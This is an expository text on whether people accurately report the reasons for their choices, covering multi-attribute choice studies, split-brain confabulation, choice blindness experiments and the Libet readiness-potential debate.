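To check someone's stated reason for a choice, a researcher needs another way to find out what influenced it. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each person make the same kind of choice a hundred times. In five studies with 1,144 people in total, they inferred from the pattern of choices how much each person cared about each feature of the options, then compared this with what the person said.

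In the first two studies, participants chose between pairs of hypothetical homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the table. In the third study, they chose between real films, which differed in attributes such as plot and dialogue, and at the end they had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked.

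Morris and colleagues then fitted several models to each person's choices. In the standard model, a person scores each home by multiplying its value on every attribute by a weight and adding up the results:

score of a home = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Here *x*₁ might be how little traffic there is and *w*₁ how much the person cares about traffic. If she keeps giving up better kitchens to get quieter streets, the fitted weight on traffic is high. The other models simplify this calculation. A person may go by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Combining these shortcuts gives six possible methods, including the standard one. Only 40 per cent of participants used the standard method. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did, and Morris and colleagues think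 this probably led them to misjudge how much people knew about their own choices.

After the hundred choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether each shortcut described what they had done. For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. People identified their method less accurately, but 35, 36 and 47 per cent got it entirely right in the three studies, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

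The next two studies repeated the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had made their test of awareness. Each new participant saw all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and tried to report that person's weights and method. These observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not. They still did worse. Their reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, and they were also less likely to identify the right method. (Researchers have since adapted this kind of design to language models.)

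These observers had much more information than those in the job-applicant study, who had only a summary of each factor. Morris and colleagues also fitted the weights separately for each person, so the new result can't come from averages hiding individual differences. It therefore counts heavily against the strong form of Nisbett and Wilson's view, which holds that people have no better access to their own reasons than an onlooker does.

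Specialists did not expect people to do so well. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for the weights. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, given by three of them. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. On average, the experts predicted that 36 per cent of people would identify their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

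### How far the result reaches

The task made accurate reporting easier than it often is. Every attribute was named in a table, whereas the woman viewing flats has to notice that the bedroom faces a busy road. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would be asked to report on it. About half of the people in the studies of homes used a single attribute, and they could score almost perfectly just by naming it. Leaving out people who used a single attribute lowers the average correlations only a little, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, so they don't account for most of the accuracy.

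The advantage over observers need not come from introspection either. A woman who has hated traffic since childhood could report a high weight on traffic from what she knows about herself, without having noticed anything about her hundred choices. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed controlling for this by asking people for their weights before they see any options, but participants in these studies gave their weights only afterwards. Morris and colleagues instead report that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers who resembled their partner in characteristics such as age and background did no better than other observers. This indirect evidence makes the explanation from self-knowledge less likely but doesn't exclude it. Carruthers could also accept the results, since on his theory the participants could interpret their own inner speech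 and mental images, which the observers didn't have.

For the report claim, whether people are right about their reasons matters more than how they know them. If the woman did choose by noise, her report is true whether she reached it by introspection, by interpreting her inner speech or by remembering a rule she had set herself.

The later studies also leave out the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson found in the shop. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the two homes and never asked whether it had affected anyone. A participant could report all nine weights correctly and still have a slight, unnoticed tendency to choose the home on the left. The two sets of results don't conflict, because the shoppers missed an influence that nobody would offer as a reason, while participants in the later studies reported on features that anyone might mention.

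### When a stated reason is likely to be true

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about what influenced them when the real influence is easy to notice and seems a plausible cause, and when few other plausible causes could mislead them. The studies of homes and films met the first two conditions but not the third. All nine attributes of a home are good reasons for renting it, so for the many people who went by only one, the other eight were plausible causes that had no effect. Most of these people named the right attribute anyway. This suggests that attending to a consideration while choosing can keep a person from crediting the wrong one later, as Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict.

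The woman's answer is therefore most believable if the flats really differed in noise, she had noise in mind when she compared them, and her friend asks soon afterwards. A written list would also help. Her answer is less believable if the flats were equally quiet or she decided out of habit. Nisbett and Wilson expected stated reasons to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget the particulars and fill in what usually matters. Even under good conditions, people are likely to miss the effects of order, position and context, because these rarely seem like reasons. Morris and colleagues suspect that choices between people are harder to report on than choices between homes, since people may not want to know, or to say, that prejudice influenced them. The experiments on choice blindness go further by asking people to explain a choice they never made.

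Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether traits such as reasoning ability and people's own ratings of their self-insight predicted accuracy, and found none that did. So if the woman tells her friend that she has always known her own mind, that gives him no more reason to believe what she says about the noise.

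## What happens when people explain a choice they did not make?

It is hard to prove that someone's stated reason is false, because researchers seldom know the true one. Neuroscientists have avoided this problem by studying patients who act on information that did not reach the half of the brain that controls their speech. Psychologists have avoided it by tricking healthy people into giving reasons for the opposite of what they chose.

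### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can speak. After the operation, much of what one half receives no longer reaches the other.

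In the late 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one of these "split-brain" patients, known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to pick matching pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left hand to a snow shovel, which matched the snow. They then asked him why he had picked those pictures. Only the left half of his brain could answer, and it had received no information about the snow. P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

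Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter". *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) describes its function as building plausible stories about how a person's behaviour came about. P.S.'s explanation is a clear case of confabulation, because the experimenters knew what had led him to the shovel. But the case doesn't suggest that he failed to choose. The right half of his brain had apparently compared the shovel with the snow and matched them, and only his explanation of the match was wrong.

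Few such patients exist, and all of them had severe epilepsy before the operation. In a healthy brain, information about the snow would have reached the speech areas. The case of P.S. therefore shows what a person may say when the real reason is unavailable, but not how often other people explain their choices without access to the real reason.

Researchers also disagree about how divided these patients are. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of view, although they couldn't compare shapes shown on opposite sides. Others replied that one half of the brain may pick up cues from what the other half does, such as a small movement. If so, it's harder to be sure what information is available to a patient's speaking half in any given test. Still, P.S. probably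 wouldn't have mentioned a chicken shed if he could have reported the snow.

### The card trick

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University found a way to get similar explanations from healthy people. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* describes their method. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked the participant which face was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and slid across the face that the participant had turned down.

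Participants detected only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. In most of the others, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected seconds earlier. The researchers called this choice blindness. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) puts total detection at no more than 26 per cent, even counting swaps that people mentioned only in an interview afterwards.

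Nisbett and Wilson had to influence people's choices secretly before they could say a reason was false. With the card trick, the experimenters only need to know which face the person pointed to. If a man says he chose a woman because he loves blondes, but he had pointed to the one with dark hair, his explanation can't be right.

### Genuine and false explanations side by side

The trick also produces false explanations that researchers can compare with ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues expected people to sound vaguer, less certain and less enthusiastic about a face they had rejected. In the 2005 study, raters who did not know which choices were real judged each explanation for emotion, detail and certainty. The researchers found no difference between the false explanations and the ordinary ones.

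For the 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues analysed 391 explanations from a new experiment with 80 people. Of these, 228 were about real choices and 163 were about swaps participants had not detected. Some people answered briefly, in about 20 words on average, and the experimenter encouraged others to talk for up to a minute. The researchers counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", pauses, laughter, nouns and adjectives. They also counted pronouns, since earlier research had found that liars refer to themselves less often.

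Only two of more than thirty measures clearly differed between explanations of real and swapped choices, and only in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9 per cent of the words people used to explain a real choice and 7.8 per cent for a swapped one, and people used slightly more positive adjectives for real choices. With so many comparisons, one or two differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and neither appeared in the explanations from 2005. The same methods showed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations.

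Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. We also can't infer much from similar wording about whether the ordinary explanations are true. Suppose a participant has forgotten what drew her to a face and makes up an answer by looking at the card in her hand. If the card shows the face she chose, she may well name the feature that did attract her, but after a swap the same method gives a false answer. So the two sets of explanations could sound alike, and even come about in the same way, even though most of the ordinary ones were correct.

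### From faces to morals and politics

Vogel counts at least 60 studies that have reproduced choice blindness, with options that include investments, voices and suspects in a line-up. In one of them, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents and had them sample their choice again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, or the teas smelled of mango and liquorice, they noticed at most a fifth of the switches at the time. In 2026, researchers also tried swaps on human annotators and language models.

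The researchers then turned to opinions. In *Lifting the veil of morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had people mark how far they agreed with moral statements on a rigged clipboard, which reversed the meaning of some statements when people turned back to them. Many participants then defended the opposite of the view they had marked. In *How the polls can be both spot on and dead wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and reported that this shifted how those people intended to vote.

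People will not defend every choice attributed to them. The woman who rented flat A would certainly notice if the agent gave her the keys to flat B. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), by a team at the University of Tübingen, cites studies in which people caught most swaps because they knew the options or cared about them. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85 per cent of swaps. People who had answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught almost every altered answer. In political surveys, people are also more likely to correct a changed answer when they feel strongly about the issue.

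### How an accepted swap affects later choices

Accepting a swap can affect what people choose next. In one experiment in Vogel's thesis, participants chose one face from each pair and later chose again from the same pairs. If they had missed a swap the first time, they were more likely to pick the face they had originally turned down.

People's opinions seem to shift more towards a choice they did not make when they give reasons for it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes*, secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to political questions. The participants' opinions moved towards the altered answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was larger among those who also had to argue for the altered answers.

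People may infer what they want from what they seem to have done, as Bem's self-perception theory would predict. Vogel describes an experiment in which 80 people dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials the computer forced the cursor to the other face, but then presented the face they had wanted as their choice. In 59 per cent of these trials, participants confidently denied choosing that face. Afterwards they were much less likely to choose it again.

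The Tübingen team offers a simpler explanation of many preference changes. Someone who was nearly indifferent between two faces may look at the wrong one, decide it will do, and later forget having preferred the other. She has then reevaluated the faces and made a new choice. This could explain a shift between two similar faces, but it fits the cursor experiment less well, because people in that experiment turned against a face they had just tried to select.

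### Failing to notice, or failing to say

In a commentary published with the 2006 paper, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that some participants might have suspected a swap but not wanted to admit it to the experimenter. Johansson and colleagues replied that many participants were astonished to learn of the swaps. They had also asked participants who reported no swaps whether they would have noticed one, and 84 per cent said yes. It would be odd for someone who had noticed several swaps and kept quiet to say this, but someone who had felt that a face was wrong and blamed her own memory could say it sincerely.

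The Tübingen team designed its study to measure whether people noticed a swapped picture without saying so. In the first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher for beauty in a competition. After 16 of these choices, a picture reappeared for five seconds, and the participant then explained why they had chosen it. In eight of the 16 cases, the picture was not the one they had chosen. Meanwhile, an eye tracker measured the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

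At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special. They then revealed the swaps and gave participants a sheet showing all 30 pairs to mark the ones they thought had been swapped. A second experiment used the same procedure with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, which made it more like the original study.

| Share of swaps that participants… | Photographs | Faces |
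|---|---|---|
| reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| marked on the sheet afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| reported at once or marked afterwards | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| never reported or marked | 7.0% | 26.1% |

(The last two rows don't add up to 100 per cent because the team set aside a few ambiguous answers.)

Participants wrongly marked only about 3 per cent of the photograph pairs without a swap, so they were not just marking pairs at random. Ten of the 41 had said nothing about any swap while explaining their choices, but later marked between six and seven of the eight swapped pairs on average. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Of 13 other participants who gave reasons for sometimes staying silent, 11 had thought they must have pressed the wrong key.

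Eight of the ten silent participants also said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures. One was visibly surprised by the first two swaps and remarked on not having chosen the picture, but still explained the choice. Someone who knowingly explains a choice they did not make is playing along with the experiment rather than confabulating.

Participants' pupils also widened more after a swapped picture than after the one they had chosen, even when they said nothing at the time. The team could tell swaps from real choices by pupil size alone about 65 per cent of the time with photographs and 61 per cent with faces, but could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones. The team calls its results conclusive evidence that people noticed swaps without saying so, and estimates that participants noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report.

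### How strong the Tübingen evidence is

The estimate of two thirds comes from the sheet, and marking a pair there doesn't show that the participant noticed the swap when it happened. Someone who has just learned about the swaps may remember preferring a picture of a lake but explaining a picture of a bridge, and only then realise that something was wrong. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* acknowledges that such later inferences may have influenced the answers. The sheet can also undercount the swaps people noticed. With faces, participants marked only about half of the swaps they had already pointed out aloud, so they may also have noticed and forgotten some they never mentioned.

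What people said before they were told about the swaps is better evidence. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the swaps, as did 11 of the 20 who answered in the experiment with faces. At least three of the people who mentioned them had said nothing during the task, so people do sometimes notice a swap without reporting it. But most of the 30 had already reported some swaps aloud, and a general remark at the end doesn't show how many of the other swaps they had noticed.

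The pupil data leave the same question open, because a person's pupils might respond to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of. Swaps that participants neither reported nor marked would be the most useful test, but the photograph experiment yielded usable recordings of only 16, from 11 people. The widening on those was not statistically significant. With faces, pupils did widen significantly on such swaps. The participants may have noticed the swaps and forgotten them, or their brains may have registered something unexpected without their becoming aware of it.

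Researchers have already disagreed about similar data. In 2023, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues measured pupil size in a choice blindness experiment. Vogel cites the result as evidence against silent noticing because pupils were almost the same size for undetected swaps and real choices. The Tübingen team cites it as support for its own view because pupils were somewhat wider for the undetected swaps.

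The Tübingen participants also had more opportunity to notice the swaps than those who saw the card trick. Half of the pictures they had to explain were wrong, and people know that computers make mistakes but don't expect a card to change as it is passed across a table. Only 10 of the 41 spoke up at the first swap, which is closer to the original result than the overall figure of 56 per cent. The team grants that its findings may not fully apply to the card trick, but sees no reason why people would notice silently only at a computer. Its results do show that the 13 per cent from 2005 measures how often people objected, and that they may have noticed more of the swaps.

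### Telling people to look for swaps

If people notice most swaps but keep quiet, asking them to report swaps should make choice blindness almost disappear. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) tested this online in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, and the figures here come from the later thesis. Two hundred people chose between pairs of faces, with eight swaps each, and could press a button to say that they actually preferred the other face. The researchers told half of them to expect swaps and try to catch them. People missed 58 per cent of the swaps without this warning and still missed 24 per cent with it.

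People who were warned about swaps had no reason to stay silent, so they probably failed to notice most of the swaps they didn't report. People who weren't warned are unlikely to have noticed more. If so, at least 24 of the 58 percentage points, or about two fifths of the swaps that unwarned people let pass, were real failures to notice. The true figure could be a little lower if some online participants were careless. The other 34 points might be swaps that people noticed and accepted, or swaps that they would have noticed only if they had been watching for them. Swaps that warned people didn't report also changed their later choices, which politeness can't explain.

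People who were not warned were less likely to detect the first swap if it came after a longer run of correct pictures. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people weigh any sense of a mismatch against their confidence that they are seeing what they chose. After enough correct pictures, a faint feeling that a face is wrong may not make them object.

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken that confidence. In their first experiment, 77 students did a computer version of the task with three swaps. For most of them, a fake Windows error appeared after the first swap, and an actor playing the researcher fixed it, either with assurance or while admitting that he lacked the skills. Before the error, each group detected between 11 and 15 per cent of swaps. On the next swap, 44 per cent of those who met the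 incompetent researcher detected it, compared with 11 per cent of those who met the competent one and 13 per cent of a group that saw no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer significant.

In a second experiment, with 41 students, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised the laboratory or criticised it. Of those who heard the criticism, 25 per cent detected the first swap, while nobody who heard the praise did. A third experiment, with 442 people online, varied only the welcome message, which again affected detection of the first swap but not of the later ones.

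Doubts about the researcher could make people notice more swaps or make them readier to mention the ones they notice. In the last two experiments, people with such doubts also rejected slightly more pictures that they had chosen, which suggests that they needed less evidence before objecting. Marchant and colleagues think that the doubts mainly made a mistake seem more likely, but they can't rule out that the doubts made mistakes less awkward to report. In either case, people who accept a swapped card may be reasoning sensibly, because they have a vague memory of a stranger's face, a card in their hand, and no reason to suspect that the researcher has switched it.

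### What this says about explanations of real choices

Suppose the agent shows the woman a photograph of the kitchen in flat B, tells her it is the kitchen in flat A, and asks what she liked about it. She might say she liked the big window. She would then be sincerely explaining a preference she never had, and it might feel to her just like explaining a real one. So her ease and certainty in saying "because it's quieter" are weak evidence that the quiet influenced her choice.

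The trick wouldn't show that she never compared the flats, because it begins only after she has decided. Likewise, people choose a face before the experimenter swaps anything, and Vogel notes that they mostly choose the same one again if there is no swap. Choice blindness therefore doesn't support the elimination claim. It doesn't test the feeling claim either, because the experimenters change what people see after the decision, not what they felt while making it.

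It is unclear whether people explain their real choices in the same way as swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for further experiments, that ordinary explanations also contain a lot of confabulation. Vogel scanned the brains of 57 healthy people while they silently explained their choices. When they explained a swap they had missed, areas that people use to think about other people's minds were more active than when they explained a real choice. The extra activity was all on the right side of the brain, which fits poorly with Gazzaniga's theory of an interpreter on the left. No area was more active for real choices. Vogel infers that people interpret themselves in both cases, but have to work harder at it after a swap. However, the extra activity could also mean that people usually remember their real reasons, and start interpreting only when they have nothing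 to remember.

Even if people always interpret themselves, their interpretations could usually be right, as the accurate reports in the studies by Morris and colleagues suggest. Outside the laboratory, people nearly always live in the flat they picked, so an explanation based on its features has a fair chance of being true. Choice blindness experiments show that people can give a false reason without realising it, especially after a quick choice between similar things that they don't much care about. The experiments can't show how often people do this in ordinary life, because the swap made the explanations false.

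## Does the feeling of deciding come after the decision?

Researchers have tried to test the feeling claim, which choice blindness experiments don't address, by measuring when people feel themselves decide. If the woman's brain had settled on flat A before she felt herself settle on it, the feeling would seem to have come too late to affect her choice. The most famous attempt studied a much simpler decision, when to move a hand.

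### Libet's clock

In 1983 Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a dot moving round a clock face and to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. During the task, electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, used a modern version of Libet's clock. The hand goes round in 2,560 milliseconds, so it takes about 213 milliseconds to move from one "hour" to the next. If someone presses a key when the hand is at 1 o'clock and reports having felt the intention at 11 o'clock, the reported intention came two hours earlier on the clock, or about 427 milliseconds before the key press.

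Libet compared these reports with the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage over the brain's movement areas that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described in 1965. The build-up is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. Libet found that the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and that people placed their conscious intention about 200 milliseconds before it (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016, *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*). The brain's preparation therefore seemed to begin about 350 milliseconds before the conscious intention.

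Libet inferred that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person consciously intends it. To conclude from this that the feeling of deciding comes after the decision, one has to assume that the brain has already decided when the readiness potential begins, that people accurately report the time of their intention, and that an intention can't affect a process already under way. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

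People might sometimes be mistaken in feeling that they decided something, and they might partly reconstruct when they decided. The feeling claim is stronger than either of these conclusions, because both could be true even if the feeling of deciding usually helps cause the act.

### A decision as the crossing of a threshold

In 2012 the neuroscientists Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the brain has not yet decided anything when the readiness potential begins. They adapted a model of perception in which the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. A driver in fog, for example, may need to look at a dark shape for a while before concluding that it is a car. In Libet's task there is no evidence about when to move, so Schurger and colleagues suggested that the total depends instead on random fluctuations in brain activity and a steady push from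 the instruction to move at some point.

Their model is called a leaky stochastic accumulator. If *x*ᵢ is the total at one moment, the total a short time Δ*t* later is

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ᵢ + (*I* − *kx*ᵢ)Δ*t* + *cξ*ᵢ√Δ*t*

Here *I* is the steady push, and *kx*ᵢ is the leak, which drains the total, *x*, faster as it rises. The noise comes from *ξ*ᵢ, a random number drawn at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and *c* sets the size of the noise. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold.

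Suppose that *I* is 0.1, *k* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, the total would rise until the push and the leak balanced, at 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and the person would never move. With noise, if *c* is 0.1, the total typically wanders about 0.1 above or below that level, so sooner or later a run of upward fluctuations carries it to 0.3. In this model, the brain commits to moving only when the total reaches the threshold, within about 150 milliseconds of the movement. That is close to when Libet's participants said they felt the urge.

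### Why averaging backwards produces a ramp

If the decision comes as late as the model implies, the early start of the readiness potential needs an explanation. A coin game shows how this can happen. A player starts at 0, adds a point for heads, subtracts one for tails, and stops on reaching 10. Every toss is fair, so a player on 7 is as likely to drop to 6 as to rise to 8.

If we line up many finished games at the final toss, we can average the scores at each toss before it. One toss before the end, every player had 9. Two tosses before, every player had 8, because anyone who had reached 10 would already have stopped. Three tosses before, players had either 7 or 9, and the average is 7.5. Four tosses before, it is 7. The average climbs steadily towards 10, although nothing was pushing any player upwards and no game was settled until the last toss. The climb appears because we looked only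 at the stretches of play that ended at 10. At other times, players also reached 7 or 8 and then fell back.

Researchers make the same kind of selection when they average EEG backwards from a movement, because they include every build-up that reached the threshold and leave out those that faded. A slow ramp appears only if the signal also changes gradually, so that a high value tends to follow another fairly high one. If each moment were unrelated to the one before, the average would stay flat and jump only at the end. In the example above, the leak is slow enough that an upward fluctuation takes about two seconds to shrink to a little over a third of its size. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, also made the noise itself change gradually, because real neural activity does.

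The model also predicts how quickly people respond when they are interrupted. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which people pressed a button either when they liked or in response to a sound they couldn't predict. If the total happens to be high when the sound comes, it has less far to rise, so the response should be quick. Schurger and colleagues did find a slow build-up before the quickest responses, and it began well before the sound. This build-up can't have been preparation to respond to the sound, because the participants didn't know it was coming.

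This makes it risky to treat the start of the readiness potential as the moment of decision, but it doesn't show that the brain works like the model. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that nobody has measured the supposed fluctuations in individual trials. They also calculate that the steady push contributes more to the total than the noise does. In the 2018 version of the model, the push can carry the total over the threshold without the noise. A process that rises predictably could therefore produce much the same data.

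Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, also found signs of consistent preparation. Participants waited for a target on a screen. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in others they skipped when instructed. Brain recordings from different trials became more alike before a skip, especially when participants had chosen the moment themselves. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise also decreased as the action approached. Something more orderly than random drift may therefore precede a spontaneous movement, though it need not be a decision.

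### Build-ups that end without a movement

The coin game suggests that a better test would be to look for the same build-up when no movement follows. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026), in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, compare the older method to studying only people who go on diets. Dieters will on average have gained weight beforehand, but they didn't decide to diet when they began gaining it, and many other people gain weight without dieting.

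In their experiment, people watched a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each picture, they saw the word "manual" if they would press a button to move on, or "automatic" if the computer would do it. The computer drew its waiting times from that person's manual trials, so in both conditions people looked at a picture for about as long and expected it to change. The team analysed EEG from 15 people, who each completed 350 to 1,400 trials.

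The usual slow build-up began between 0.53 and 1.13 seconds before button presses, depending on how the team defined its start. A weaker build-up appeared before some of the automatic changes, when nobody moved. The team then trained a machine-learning program to distinguish the two kinds of trial using half a second of EEG at a time. They scored it by how often it would rate a random manual trial as more likely to be manual than a random automatic one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. The program scored close to 0.5 until about a tenth of a second before the press, and reached 0.87 just after it.

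Previous studies had claimed to predict movements much further in advance, but they compared the EEG just before a movement with EEG from earlier in the same trial. When Jeay-Bizot and colleagues made the same comparison with their own data, they too seemed able to predict the press one to two seconds sooner. They got a similar result from simulated noise that contained no information about any movement. In a slowly changing signal, two moments far apart will usually differ, whether or not anyone is about to act.

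The team makes the same criticism of animal research. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that activity across a mouse's cortex predicts its actions several seconds ahead. But that study compared activity before an action with activity at other moments in trials that also ended in action, so it too lacked a condition without movement.

The journal eLife published the preprint with its reviews, before any revision. One reviewer objected that the main claim rests on failing to find an early difference in only 15 people. A program that detects the strong signals around a movement might still miss weak ones half a second earlier, and its average score was slightly above chance before the final tenth of a second. The reviewer also noted that a score for that moment uses EEG from up to 0.6 seconds before the press. The second reviewer said the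 two conditions differ in whether people moved, so the experiment is more informative about movement than about intention. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept that individual neurons could encode an early commitment that EEG can't detect. Their result is strong evidence that an early ramp in the averaged EEG doesn't amount to an early decision, but weaker evidence about when the decision occurs.

### Deciding when and deciding which

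The experimenter told Libet's participants what to do, so they decided only when to do it, and they had no reason to prefer one moment to another. The woman had to decide which flat to rent, and she had plenty of reasons to prefer one to another. If noise settles a decision when there is no reason to prefer any option, her decision may work quite differently.

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of decision in the same 18 people. On each trial, participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, the charity they picked could receive $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. They had rated the charities beforehand, so the researchers could check whether the choices matched these ratings.

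In blocks where the choice of charity had consequences, participants chose in line with their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time and took 2.3 seconds on average. In the arbitrary blocks, they took about one second, and their choices matched their ratings 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. They also slowed down when they liked two charities about equally, but only if the choice had consequences.

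A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices but not before the consequential ones. In the last second before the key press, the voltage sloped significantly downwards in 14 of the 18 people for arbitrary choices and in five for consequential ones. The difference remained when Maoz and colleagues compared the slowest people in the arbitrary blocks with the fastest in the consequential ones, so it probably isn't just a result of consequential choices taking longer. The difference matches what they expected if random fluctuations settle the arbitrary choices and the value of each charity mostly settles the consequential ones.

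The evidence that the readiness potential was completely absent before consequential choices is only moderate, and other researchers have reported a larger one before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. Maoz and colleagues also didn't ask when people became aware of deciding. Their experiment gives a good reason not to apply Libet's finding to choices like the woman's, but it doesn't show that conscious thought caused the decisions to donate.

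A different signal may track the comparison. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, asked 49 adults to collect coloured balloons. On free trials, participants picked one of a balloon's two colours. On forced trials, the balloon had only one colour, which they had to accept. In both cases they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and only then indicated the colour. This kept the decision about colour separate from any decision about which hand to use.

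Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86. In both cases, a positive signal over the back of the head rose until the response. It rose more steeply when people responded quickly, but reached about the same height however long they took. A process that accumulates evidence up to a fixed threshold should behave this way, because stronger evidence accumulates faster. Rhythms over the movement areas followed a broadly similar course. The readiness potential, which the team measured over the left side of the brain, fitted this pattern less well and looked more like a late step in releasing the key press.

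Fong and colleagues found no reliable difference between free and forced choices in any of these signals just before the response. They conclude that people build up evidence for a free choice in much the same way as they do when identifying a colour, except that some of the evidence comes from their own preferences and goals. Similar signals don't prove that the processes are identical, and the team did not vary how much anybody liked a colour. *The neurophysiology underlying Hick's law* instead reports a dissociation between free and forced choices among two, four or eight options, with forced choices slowing steeply as options were added. But if Fong and colleagues are right, a gradual build-up in the brain can be part of comparing options, so a build-up before a choice doesn't always mean that the person has already chosen.

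The same caution applies to a 2008 brain-imaging experiment in which people chose between two buttons. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain activity from several seconds before each press to predict which button the person would choose. They were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The activity could reflect an early leaning that often changes. A letting agent who knew the woman's previous addresses might predict her next flat equally well before she had seen it.

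### Feeling that one caused someone else's act

The feeling of having decided can be wrong, whatever the brain does before a decision. In 1999 Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this with an experiment named after the *I Spy* picture books. They meant it to support Wegner's theory that people infer from their thoughts that they willed an action.

In one experiment, two people rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 objects. Every half minute or so they stopped the cursor, and each rated how much they had intended that stop. One was working for the experimenters. Both wore headphones, and the real participant heard music and occasional words, some of which named objects in the picture.

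On some trials, the experimenters secretly told their accomplice to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. People rated the stop as more their own when they heard the word one or five seconds before it than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether hearing a word led people to steer towards the object. When the accomplice let participants choose where to stop, they stopped no closer to the objects they had heard named.

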